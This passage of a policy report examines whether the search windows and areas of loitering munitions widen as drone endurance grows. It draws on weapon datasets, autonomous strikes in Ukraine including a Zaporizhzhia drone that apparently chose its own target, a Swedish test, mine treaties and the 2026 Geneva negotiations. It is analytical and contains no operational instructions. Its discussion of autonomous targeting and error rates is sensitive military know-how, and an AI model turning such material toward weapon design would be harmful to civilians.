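In the SIPRI data, the finished munitions could fly for longer on average than the cancelled ones. Boulanin and Verbruggen list four finished munitions that can attack by themselves, with endurances from two to nine hours and an average of five. The three cancelled ones for which they have a figure average less than two hours. Long endurance clearly did not put buyers off. But all four finished munitions are Israeli and all three cancelled ones are American or German, so the pattern may reflect what the Israeli armed forces wanted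 rather than endurance itself.

Buyers can also tighten the bounds of a weapon that already works. The South Korean company DODAAM designed a gun turret, the Super aEgis II, to detect, warn and shoot people without an operator. The turret doesn't fly, so flight time doesn't limit it, and the company claims it can lock on to a person three kilometres away by day. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM gave it three modes. In the strictest, an operator has to enter a password and give the order to fire. According to the company, every user has chosen that mode.

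This kind of restraint is the strongest evidence against a ratchet, because customers asked for it without waiting for an accident. The evidence is limited, though, because the manufacturer is the only source for how customers have set their turrets, and the fully autonomous mode is still in the software.

### What three lists of munitions show

Individual cases can mislead, so larger collections are useful. Researchers compiled three before or shortly after 2022, each covering something different.

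Boulanin and Verbruggen spent a year collecting data on military systems from open sources and interviews with experts. Bode and Watts count 381 systems in the dataset. Boulanin and Verbruggen included only loitering weapons that could stay in the air for about half an hour or more, which excluded the American Switchblade, a small munition that flies for ten minutes. They also marked entries with conflicting or missing sources. Most of the loitering weapons they found were remotely controlled. Only four in service could find, track and attack targets on their own: the Harpy, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K, a smaller Israeli munition that can fly for three hours.

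The Bard guide has basic figures for 29 munitions and names four more. It includes projects that never found a buyer, and the researchers did not record for each one how much an operator controls. It is most useful for endurance, which it lists for 23 munitions. Of these, 12 could fly for an hour or less. The designs that appeared in 2016 ranged from a Turkish munition with about twelve minutes of flight to the Harpy NG with nine hours. Endurance across the group did not simply rise each year, because manufacturers were building both small munitions for infantry and large ones for attacks far behind the front, and the small ones pulled the typical endurance down.

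Bode and Watts chose their 24 munitions to cover the established Israeli and American makers, newer ones in countries such as Turkey, Poland and China, and weapons that had seen combat. They added a few failures for comparison. They relied first on manufacturers and defence ministries, then on news reports, older lists and social media. Native speakers helped with the Chinese and Russian material. They left out armed groups' drones and Iran's Shahed-136, partly because they doubted that the Shahed-136 counts as a loitering munition.

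All 24 can navigate by themselves to some extent, and the makers of most say a person must approve each strike. At least eight seem to have software that recognises targets or objects.

Whether endurance and autonomy go together depends on the list used and the definition of autonomy. The following combines the Bard endurance figures with SIPRI's four autonomous munitions.

| Endurance | Munitions in the Bard guide | Autonomous, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen |
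|---|---|---|
| Three hours or more | 7 | 3 |
| Under three hours | 16 | 1 |

The type of target may explain the apparent link between endurance and autonomy. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that the autonomous mode seems to be only for attacks on air defences, and munitions that hunt air defences have to fly a long way to reach them. The Hero 900, an Israeli munition that flies for seven hours, is not among SIPRI's four.

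By contrast, target recognition software appears mostly in munitions that cannot stay up for long. Bode and Watts count eight munitions with such software, and none of the three radar hunters in their catalogue is among them. Six of the eight are anti-personnel weapons, which tend to be small, including the Switchblade that flies for ten minutes. Recognition software doesn't mean that a munition strikes on its own, since it can also help an operator find targets. But an army would need it to attack tanks or soldiers without an operator.

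An engagement area can also grow while endurance stays the same. Polish, Turkish and Chinese manufacturers have promoted versions of small munitions that other drones can launch in flight. An American company has launched a Switchblade from a jet drone, and its officials said this extended the munition's reach "by orders of magnitude". The search would still last ten minutes, but it could now take place far from any soldier who has seen the area.

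The Israeli company Rafael lets users of its Spike Firefly munition replace the warhead with a second battery, which doubles the flight time from fifteen minutes to thirty but leaves the weapon unable to attack.

### Brochures and settings

All three lists rely heavily on brochures, which manufacturers have reasons to slant. Bode and Watts point out that companies may play up autonomy when they are selling and play it down when international bodies are watching. The Kargu-2, a small Turkish munition, shows how hard it is to check manufacturers' claims. In 2021 a UN panel of experts suggested that Kargu-2s might have attacked fighters in Libya without immediate human supervision. The chief executive of the manufacturer, STM, replied that the company's autonomous technology was mostly for navigation. Outsiders have not been able to settle who was right, because a strike can leave the same wreckage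 whether or not an operator approved it.

Watts and Bode say they have neither used the weapons nor watched tests of them, and don't know the rules of engagement armies follow when using them, so they ask readers to treat the entries as indicative. A munition may have an autonomous mode that no army has ever switched on, or an army may have used that mode many times without outsiders noticing.

The lists also overlap. Boulanin and Verbruggen used the Bard guide, and Bode and Watts used both the guide and Boulanin and Verbruggen's list. Both later lists describe the Harpy as fully autonomous, but they may be repeating a single claim from IAI.

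Cancelled programmes have left even less information behind. Companies stop updating their websites, and the officials who cancelled the programmes rarely explain why in public, so the only record may be a sentence in a history book. Boulanin and Verbruggen suggested in 2017 that diplomats working on autonomous weapons should look into the debate over LOCAAS. Records of that debate would probably be more useful than another list of endurance figures, because someone in the Air Force must have argued about how much unsupervised search was too much.

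Even good records of what a weapon can do would not show that the limits on its use had changed. If Boulanin and Verbruggen are right about the Harop's two modes, an army that bought Harops to use with an operator could send them out the next day to hunt radars unsupervised for six hours. The weapon's endurance, sensors and entry in every list would stay the same.

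## What has happened since 2022

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the Russian and Ukrainian armies have flown large numbers of attack drones and jammed each other's radio links. The war has produced better evidence than manufacturers' brochures, including wrecked drones that investigators have taken apart. But neither army publishes the time limits it sets on autonomous weapons, so outsiders have to infer them from press reports and from officials and manufacturers, who often have a stake in what is reported.

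### The last seconds of the flight

A pilot is most likely to lose the video just before impact, because the defender's jammers are near the target and the diving drone drops behind trees and buildings. Both armies have responded with software that keeps tracking the target after the pilot loses the video. According to the Hindustan Times article *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, an operator finds and designates a target, and the software steers for the final seconds. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Both sides have flown drones with machine vision for about two years and now use the method routinely.

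*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses drones with last-mile targeting separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons likewise excludes these drones.

The software controls the drone only briefly. In tests in September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry required each drone to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 500 metres in 25 seconds, and the pilot has looked at the target just before then. The length of this period depends on how far away the software can lock on, so a bigger battery doesn't extend it.

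The ministry also said that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It published no baseline for that figure, which counts only successes and so can't show how often a lock shifted to the wrong object. The ministry added that a human decides whether to use the technology, which is a weaker assurance than saying that a human chooses every target.

The pilot's choice may also mean less as the software improves. *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found It, Hit It"), an October 2026 Radio Svoboda report by Vasyl Martyshchenko, quotes an admirer of the technology who says that you may not even see the target while the AI sees it from a kilometre away. A pilot who approves a box around a shape too small to make out has formally chosen the target, but is relying on the software to identify it. At the same speed, flying that kilometre takes only 50 seconds, so a time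 limit would not address the problem.

Ukrainian units have also let software time some attacks. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes small swarms whose software decides which drone attacks first and when. A human still makes the decision to use lethal force. "You set the target and they do the rest," said an officer whose unit had used the system more than 100 times. The significance of this depends on how long the swarm may wait before attacking, which nobody has published. If it can wait an hour, the officer's knowledge of the target may be an hour old when the first drone attacks.

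### Drones that search for themselves

Two reports from Ukraine describe drones that found their own targets, one on each side. The Ukrainian case is earlier and less certain. According to *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware), a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry confirmed that the country used such drones to kill soldiers in 2024, and that these were the first autonomous killings of humans. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls it the "Terminator" test and describes the machine as making the final decision.

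No search area or time limit has been made public, and the claim rests on the word of someone in an industry that sells such drones. It is slightly more credible because it is awkward for a Ukrainian to admit. Small Wars Journal describes the test as a one-off and says that Ukraine's rules currently prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack. The drone-maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, wants those rules changed. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only for the last step.

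If the report is true, Ukraine tried an unsupervised search in 2024 and still prohibited the practice two years later. Under the ratchet argument, a successful trial should have become normal practice sooner, especially in an army short of soldiers.

The evidence for the Russian case is much better. On 6 July 2026 a small fixed-wing drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. Operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three of them. According to the Hindustan Times, a New York Times investigation published on 24 August concluded that the drone's software had chosen its target, most likely propane tanks of the kind its makers had trained it to recognise.

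The wreckage supports this conclusion. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and investigators could read the code that specified what to attack. In Libya, wreckage could not show whether an operator had approved a strike, but these drones could not have contacted an operator for approval. The main weakness of this evidence is that the investigators and air-defence commanders who examined the wreckage work for one of the warring sides. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

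The next day, Euronews reported "no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons" (*UN and Red Cross warn risks have intensified*, 2026). Euronews may not have seen the investigation, or may have wanted confirmation from a neutral body. Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon is autonomous if nobody can contact it and it matches objects against a trained category, however short its flight.

The flight was almost certainly short. Even if the crew launched the drone 20 kilometres behind the front, it would have reached the petrol station in about twenty minutes at 100 kilometres an hour. So the best-documented case of autonomous search in this war did not depend on long endurance.

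A short time limit also did little to protect the people below. A limit that is cautious over empty farmland would be reckless over a city with 200 lookalikes in each square kilometre. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and sees a strip 200 metres wide covers one square kilometre in three minutes. At the earlier invented error rate of one lookalike in 200, it would have a 63% chance of attacking something in that time, even with no real target present.

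The software at Zaporizhzhia may have identified its target correctly. If it was set to find propane tanks and flew at them, the fault lay with the people who made them a target profile and sent the drone into a city. A petrol station is a civilian object unless its fuel or use serves the enemy's military action, so somebody needs to check each one. The operators seem to have loosened the limits on target type and surroundings without needing a long time window.

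Ukrainian commentators describe a similar division of labour for their own drones but are more cautious about distance. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, one expert said an operator can guide a drone to the target area, where it searches by itself if the link fails. But he thought sending one 200 kilometres alone would be risky, because an error along the way could turn it against friendly forces or civilians. This reluctance is hard to reconcile with the ratchet argument, though it is an outside expert's opinion and not an order to any unit.

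Ukraine's restraint does not seem to come from a lack of means. Smith notes in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the defence ministry has more than two million hours of drone footage for training software. He calls the step to autonomous attack within set bounds more a decision about doctrine than an engineering breakthrough. He also thinks geography matters, because the hardest technical problem is telling a military truck from a civilian one, and a depopulated front has fewer civilians to confuse the software. A commander could therefore reasonably allow a search in an abandoned village and refuse one 14 kilometres further on.

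### Five minutes over a Swedish test range

Researchers have better figures for a demonstration in Sweden than for any of these attacks. In January 2026 BAE Systems Bofors, the Swedish subsidiary of a British arms company, hosted a three-day event called Winter Demo 2026 at Karlskoga. The company showed a drone from its Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme, with software by Scaleout Systems, an Uppsala start-up.

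People set the mission's limits, including the area on a map, and one of them pressed a button to start it. The drone flew over a snow-covered range, then detected and located several objects. The software ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and the drone flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320. Nobody has published the size of the area.

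TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* adds that a pilot stood by throughout, with a continuous connection, and did not have to step in. The flight showed that the software could do its work on board without using this link, not that the drone had no link, as some headlines implied. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* makes a similarly limited claim, that the drone did not rely on outside processing or on continuous radio contact to adjust its flight path. A test with the radio switched off, or with an enemy jamming satellite navigation, would have been harder.

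BAE's account of the event leaves out the strike and focuses on the start-ups that attended, perhaps because the company was cautious about publicity or cared more about the start-ups.

The demonstration shows that a small drone can search a bounded area and attack what it finds, but one success in one attempt provides very little evidence about error rates. A weapon that works only one time in twenty would have a 5% chance of passing the same test, so the result cannot rule out a success rate that low at the usual 95% standard.

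Evidence about long searches is weaker still. If wrong strikes occurred at a constant rate, 200 seconds without one would be compatible with a rate of up to 54 an hour. To show with 95% confidence that a drone makes less than one wrong strike per nine hours, testers would need about 27 hours of searching without one, or 486 flights as long as the Swedish one. Those short flights would still not reproduce a nine-hour search, during which the light changes, traffic starts moving and the commander's information becomes outdated.

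The organisers also chose what was on the range. An armoured vehicle in snow on a closed range, with no buses or tractors to confuse the software, is close to the easiest case. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, said in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in the desert will not work well in a city. His remedy is to release several new versions of the software within a day or a single operation, as it learns from new data. That could reduce errors, but a test result applies only to the version tested, and an army could be using a different one by the evening.

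When Tom's Hardware reported on ALMA, Sweden had not ordered it and no one had used it in combat. The mission's 200 seconds of search were therefore the engineers' choice for a demonstration, and are not evidence of what a Swedish commander would authorise.

### Longer reach without a longer search

Drones that fly hundreds of kilometres seem most likely to have wider engagement bounds, but they may spend most of a long flight travelling and search for targets only at the end, or not at all.

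Ukraine's longest-range strikes probably involved no search for new targets. *Тотальна війна дронів* ("Total Drone War"), a September 2026 article in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, mentions strikes by Ukraine's special operations forces on two gas-condensate plants more than 3,000 kilometres from the border. A plant doesn't move and planners can study it for months, so they can set the target before launch. A drone that flies three times as far to reach such a target doesn't need a larger engagement area there.

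Russia's long-range Geran drones derive from Iran's Shahed-136. According to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told the BBC in December that Russia was already attacking Kyiv with AI-equipped Gerans and Zaporizhzhia with a smaller drone, the Molniya. He said that automatic recognition still made a significant number of errors, and that Russia planned to build more Gerans and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and equip them with AI.

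Lee is a well-informed analyst, but this is one person's assessment, relayed by two news organisations, and it doesn't specify what the software does. The software might correct the drone's aim at a building planners have chosen, which would keep the engagement area tiny, or it might search a district for anything resembling a power station. Nobody has published a search area or time limit for these flights.

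Accounts from the Middle East also leave unclear whether drones choose their own targets. In December 2025 US Central Command announced that it had stationed a squadron of long-range one-way drones there, called LUCAS, and described them as designed to operate autonomously. That could mean that they navigate to fixed coordinates on their own or that they find their own targets. In May 2025 Pakistan's army said it had shot down Harops, an older kind of long-endurance munition, launched by India. Outsiders do not know whether the Indian crews used the Harop's supervised mode or its autonomous one.

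In August 2026 Sweden bought drones from the Danish company Nordic Wing that separate the search from the weapon (Hill, 2026, *Sweden buys recce-strike vehicles, coupled by common software*). The Astero reconnaissance drone finds and tracks targets and relays live video, and the Raptor 2 loitering munition strikes them, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *A dream come true*. If a person watches the video and picks the target, extra endurance lets that person observe the ground for longer without giving the munition more authority. The software linking the two could one day pass targets to the munition without that person, but the published descriptions don't suggest that Sweden bought it for this.

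The Geran's longer reach may have come with a wider authorised window. For the rest of these drones, there is either no sign of a wider window or good reason to think the window did not widen.

### Spreading fast, or still rare

The ICRC holds that the limits are already under pressure. Its position paper describes current use as mostly limited to missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians. It then lists trends that could erode those limits, including AI in targeting, swarms, more autonomy generally, and a broadening of "the types of targets and the situations of use", with loitering munitions as an example.

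For these trends the ICRC cites five sources, dated between 2021 and April 2025:

- a European Parliament briefing on defence and artificial intelligence
- an essay on military AI from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank
- a list of ten weapons with increasing autonomy, from the monitoring project Automated Research
- Bode and Watts's work on loitering munitions
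- the UN panel's report on Libya.

This evidence only weakly supports a claim about how armies use the weapons. Bode and Watts doubted that armies were using loitering munitions autonomously, and the Libyan case is still in dispute. The ICRC's wording also varies. Its paper's summary describes the loosening of constraints as a trend already under way, while the body refers to trends in military "interest and investment". In a set of questions and answers, the ICRC refers to "an apparent military interest in loosening constraints", the wording its sources best support.

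The Zaporizhzhia strike happened too late to be included in the paper, but it is better evidence than anything in it. It fits the ICRC's description well because it involved a new type of target in a new kind of place. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) also complained that diplomats in Geneva had removed from their draft text a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, which would have ruled out petrol stations.

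The ICRC describes a trend in where armies use these weapons and against what. It does not claim that time limits are getting longer, so the trend does not show that engagement windows have grown with endurance.

In another paper from August, the ICRC (2026) wrote that autonomous weapons are "here – and spreading fast". However, according to activists cited in an Associated Press report from November 2026 (WFTV, 2026), armies have used armed drones that strike independently in some instances in conflict zones but have not rolled them out widely.

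Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The ICRC counts mines and ships' automatic guns, which were widespread long ago, while the Associated Press was writing about drones with AI. The activists are fairly credible on those drones, because people campaigning for a treaty have little reason to play down the problem. However, they gave no count, and drones that strike far behind the front might leave few witnesses. A reasonable reading of both sources is that use is rare but has started, in a place where the limits on surroundings were weak.

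### What jamming and a shortage of pilots explain

Most of the drone autonomy in Ukraine is a response to jamming. The experts UNN interviewed named electronic warfare as one of its main drivers, and last-mile guidance exists because links fail in the final seconds of flight. Armies can also counter jamming without letting drones choose targets. Both sides fly drones controlled through an optical fibre, which jammers can't affect, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The fibre limits the drone's range, which makes it less useful on long flights, where the loss of human judgement would matter most.

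A shortage of pilots has led to a different sort of autonomy. Focus, citing Business Insider, reported that soldiers were asking developers to let one person run several machines, and that one Ukrainian company now supplies a drone that flies to an area and returns almost at the press of a button. The defence ministry said over 70 AI and computer-vision systems were in use by August 2026, and it wants such software on every front-line drone. An operator still made the final decision on targets, and experts told the magazine that much of what people call autonomy is closer to advanced automation.

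Automating the flight saves more of a pilot's time than automating the strike. If a flight lasts fifteen minutes and the software steers for only the last 25 seconds, the pilot does about 3% less flying. If the software flies the whole way and the operator spends one minute checking and approving the target, one person could handle up to fifteen drones, provided they don't all arrive together. An army can therefore relieve most of a pilot shortage without widening the engagement bounds, as long as the operator's link to the drones holds.

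In a test in Florida on 13 January 2026, one operator assigned targets to three drones and authorised the strikes, and the drones then hit three targets at the same time, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. The account comes from Auterion, which sells the software.

The table sets out how far each cause can explain the practices seen so far.

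| Practice | Jamming | Shortage of pilots | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance in the last seconds | The main cause | Saves little of a pilot's time | None, since the lock-on distance sets the time |
| One operator for several drones | Makes it harder, because approvals need a link | The main cause | Slight, as longer flights tie up more pilots |
| Search without a link, as at Zaporizhzhia | Probable cause, along with avoiding detection | Possible | None visible on so short a flight |
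| Recognition software on Gerans | Probable, where satellite navigation fails | Slight, since most follow preset routes | Possible, if spare fuel becomes search time |

### The two tests for a ratchet

The first test, whether authorised windows lengthen after endurance rises, still needs launch records that nobody outside the armed forces has. The public evidence points weakly against an effect of endurance, because the clearest case of autonomous search involved a short flight and the longest flights were against fixed targets. However, long, unsupervised searches at sea or deep behind the lines may have gone unreported.

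The second test is whether windows stay long after the reason for lengthening them ends. Jamming in Ukraine has not ended, so this war can't yet provide a full test. Units that are in quiet sectors or switch to fibre could provide a partial one now. If their pilots go back to choosing every target, the autonomy was a response to jamming. If they keep letting the software choose out of habit, that would be the first real sign of a ratchet.

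Ukraine's prohibition on fully autonomous final targeting is the best evidence to the contrary, since it has apparently remained in place despite two years of pressure from jamming and manufacturers. But this doesn't show that an army could restore such a rule after dropping it.

Russia's plans for the Geran could test more directly whether an army uses endurance it has already paid for. A drone with a range of 1,500 kilometres and a target 500 kilometres away has more than five hours of flying time to spare at 180 kilometres an hour. Russia bought that range to reach distant cities. Once the drone carries recognition software, Russia would need only to change its settings to make it search for other targets in those spare hours. Investigators could look for those settings in the wreckage, as they did at Zaporizhzhia.

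## Time and area limits in treaties and military policy

Governments have set time limits for sea mines and landmines, but no treaty limits how long a Geran may search for targets. In 2026, governments argued in Geneva over a looser kind of limit for autonomous weapons in general.

A legal limit can be a fixed number or a standard. If a rule says a mine must become harmless after one hour, anyone can check compliance by timing it. A standard, such as a duration that suits the context, requires someone to judge the right figure for each case. Tripling a weapon's endurance does not change a one-hour limit. It should not change the duration that suits a particular town either, but the person judging that duration may allow more time because the weapon can stay longer.

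### One hour for a drifting mine

Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking neutral ships off China after the fighting ended. Governments responded in 1907 with the eighth Hague Convention, which covers contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. A moored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks free, and a torpedo as soon as it misses.

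For mines that stay on their moorings, the Convention requires warring states to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time, but the delegates did not define how long that was. Fishing crews still haul up mines from both world wars.

The one-hour limit on drifting mines also restricts the area they can reach. In a two-knot current, a mine travels at most two nautical miles before it must be harmless. A loitering munition has an engine and can go much farther in the same time, so a time limit that worked for mines would be much weaker for loitering munitions unless it also covered area.

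Navies have not always obeyed these rules. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition ships found live Iraqi mines adrift, and the US Defense Department told Congress that Iraq had broken the 1907 rules. In September 2022 a drifting mine damaged a Romanian minesweeper in the Black Sea, where Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for the loose mines.

The 1907 Hague Convention's one-hour limit has not been lengthened, although mines have improved. The Convention covers only contact mines, so it did not apply to the mines Germany was laying by 1939 that reacted to a ship's magnetic field. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare written by lawyers and naval officers, kept the one-hour limit and applied it to every free-floating mine, but the manual does not bind any state.

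### Thirty days and 120 days for scattered landmines

Aircraft and artillery can scatter landmines over a wide area faster than anyone can map them. In 1980, Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place, regulated such mines mostly by setting a standard. An army had to either record where the mines were or use mines that would disable themselves once they were no longer expected to serve their military purpose.

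In 1996 governments amended the protocol and added numbers for scattered anti-personnel mines:

- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- Each mine needs a back-up feature that makes it go dead, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 anti-personnel mines, the protocol allows up to 1,000 to remain after a month, but only ten to still work after four months. The same figures apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol kept a general standard instead of fixed figures. These mines need a self-destruct or neutralising mechanism "to the extent feasible", with a back-up that deactivates the mine when it no longer serves its military purpose. An army that wants to block a road for two years can therefore say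 that the mines serve their purpose for that long.

The protocol let states delay compliance for older anti-personnel mines for up to nine years after it took effect in December 1998, and China and Pakistan did so. Even when an army uses the required type of mine, the failure rate is hard to verify. US congressional auditors reported in 2002 that contractors clearing part of Kuwait had found far more unexploded American mines than expected from the advertised failure rate. In Ukraine, deminers have found scattered "butterfly" mines of the Soviet PFM-1 family, whose basic version has no self-destruct mechanism. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the amended protocol, and each has accused the other of scattering these mines.

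The figures were also generous from the start. American scattered mines could already self-destruct after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, so the legal limit of 30 days was 180 times the shortest setting. It has not been lowered since, although the fuses for much shorter limits existed before 1996. A fixed limit does not loosen or tighten as hardware improves.

The anti-personnel mines that the United States gave Ukraine in November 2024 became inert sooner than the legal maximum, after between four hours and two weeks, according to American officials. This is limited evidence against the worry that armies will treat a legal maximum as the normal setting, because the United States has hardly used such mines since 1991.

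### Cluster munitions that search as they fall

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives. It exempts a munition with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target object, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates it.

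These conditions allow artillery shells such as the German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish Bonus. Each shell releases two submunitions that scan the ground for armoured vehicles as they fall and fire at what they find, which makes them autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. The American CBU-97 bomb works similarly but carries ten submunitions, which release 40 warheads between them, so it fails the conditions whether one counts submunitions or warheads.

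None of the five conditions limits how long or how widely a submunition may search, because a submunition on a parachute has only seconds before it lands. A submunition with wings and a motor could search for an hour and still meet all five conditions. The exact figures the negotiators set for the number and weight of submunitions would not limit its endurance.

Parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023, and there are no confirmed cases of a party using cluster munitions since joining. But Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the convention.

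### The landmine ban and the states that left it

Many governments thought the 1996 landmine rules were too weak. Canada invited them to negotiate a full ban outside the CCW, where one objection can block an agreement. The resulting 1997 Mine Ban Convention prohibits all anti-personnel mines, including ones that destroy themselves after four hours. The United States had sought exceptions and did not sign. More than 160 states joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines.

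Over 17 years, the rules for scattered anti-personnel mines went from a general standard to numerical limits and then, for most states, to a ban. This is good evidence that limits on weapons can tighten over time, though these mines were not becoming much more useful to armies during that period.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, five countries left the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, and their governments said the military threat had grown. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the treaty has no procedure for suspension, and a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the conflict ends.

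The five states remain parties to the amended protocol of 1996, so its 30-day and 120-day rules still apply to them. They also had not turned against arms control in general. For example, *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025), a joint paper by 42 parties including Finland, thanked the chair of the Geneva talks for his draft text on autonomous weapons.

These withdrawals are weak evidence that improved hardware loosens limits, because better mines did not cause them. But short-lived fuses helped to justify one exception, when American officials defended sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, then fully bound by the ban, partly on the ground that the mines soon became inactive. A time limit can therefore be used to argue that loosening a total ban is safe.

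Leaving a treaty is a public act. Each of the five parliaments voted, and each government gave six months' notice. By contrast, a commander can quickly lengthen a search window without telling anyone outside the unit. We will not know whether the withdrawals are permanent until the threat from Russia recedes and the five governments decide whether to rejoin.

### Policies that leave the figure to the commander

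The best-known national policy on autonomous weapons is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. It requires testing to ensure that a weapon completes its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get further input from the operator. The first version, from 2012, mentioned only the timeframe. The department added the geographic area in January 2023, tightening the standard as drones improved.

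However, the directive contains no figure, and the limit is whatever the commander intends. It protects against a munition that is supposed to search for 20 minutes and continues for 40, but a nine-hour search meets the requirement if the commander intends it.

Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. An army is most likely to claim an urgent need in a war with heavy jamming, when commanders would also want longer time windows.

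Sari (2026), a working paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, still cites the 2023 version of the directive, but the politics around it have changed. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, President Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Hegseth issued a memo on speeding up military AI in January 2026. The department could replace the directive without a vote in Congress.

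Other limits may depend on the department's policy. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, cites alleged wording from OpenAI's contract with the department that bars using the company's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". If this wording is accurate, loosening the policy would also loosen the contract's limit. The directive calls for appropriate levels of human judgment, so it is unclear how often it requires "control".

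Britain's Ministry of Defence uses a different standard in its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or controlling it through settings that people choose beforehand. For a weapon over a crowded town, the standard gives a legal adviser grounds to shorten the time window that the commander intends. But the policy also sets no numerical limit, and the people who judge the context belong to the same armed forces that want to attack the target.

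### How "duration, geographical scope" fared in Geneva

The GGE on LAWS in Geneva tried to agree on a similar international standard. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group's 2023 report called for states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The group's December 2025 draft listed "duration, geographical scope" beside the number of engagements, and included the rule against a weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters.

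| Version | Duration and geographical scope | Number of engagements | Limit on the weapon changing its own parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Included | Included | Included |
| Start of the last session, around 1 September 2026 | Included, but as something users "can" limit | Removed | Included |
| Final report, 4 September 2026 | Probably included | Probably absent | Probably removed |

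UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists further drafts dated 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026. The phrase was presumably in the June and July drafts, since it appeared both before and after them. The reference to the number of engagements seems to have lasted until late August. The ICRC responded to the July draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which asked for two missing provisions but did not mention that reference. Within days, several delegations were asking for the reference to be restored.

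In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the final session, Norway argued that capping the number of strikes allowed before someone must renew the authority is a very practical way to keep the results in line with what the commander decided. Nigeria called the cap a concrete safeguard. Others evidently thought the broader phrase "scale of operation" already covered it.

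The verb also became weaker, and Bangladesh objected that "can limit" and similar wording risked turning safeguards into options. The ICRC read "can" as meaning that users must be able to limit a weapon's duration and area, even if they don't always do so. It still wanted every listed measure to be compulsory, and pointed out that none sets a maximum area or time. Canada and Israel did not regard the list as obligations, and Israel described it as practical tools for some circumstances.

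Israel also wanted the rule on mission parameters to let a weapon modify its own parameters unless the change would violate the law of war. The December draft would bar a munition with a two-hour window from extending it to three hours. Israel's version would allow the extension if it was lawful, with only software to determine whether it was.

On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he described one measure as essentially following the 2023 report. Judging by its place in the list, this was almost certainly the measure on duration and scope. Switzerland said the text was already the minimum and warned against further cuts.

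The experts adopted their report the next night, after more cuts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. Its list of deleted references includes those to predictability, reliability and ethical considerations, but not duration or geographical scope. France did not name those two among the missing elements the following week either, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. At the same meeting, Italy said the report still had concrete measures on control, though Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance. The phrase on duration and geographical scope therefore probably survived, without a numerical limit.

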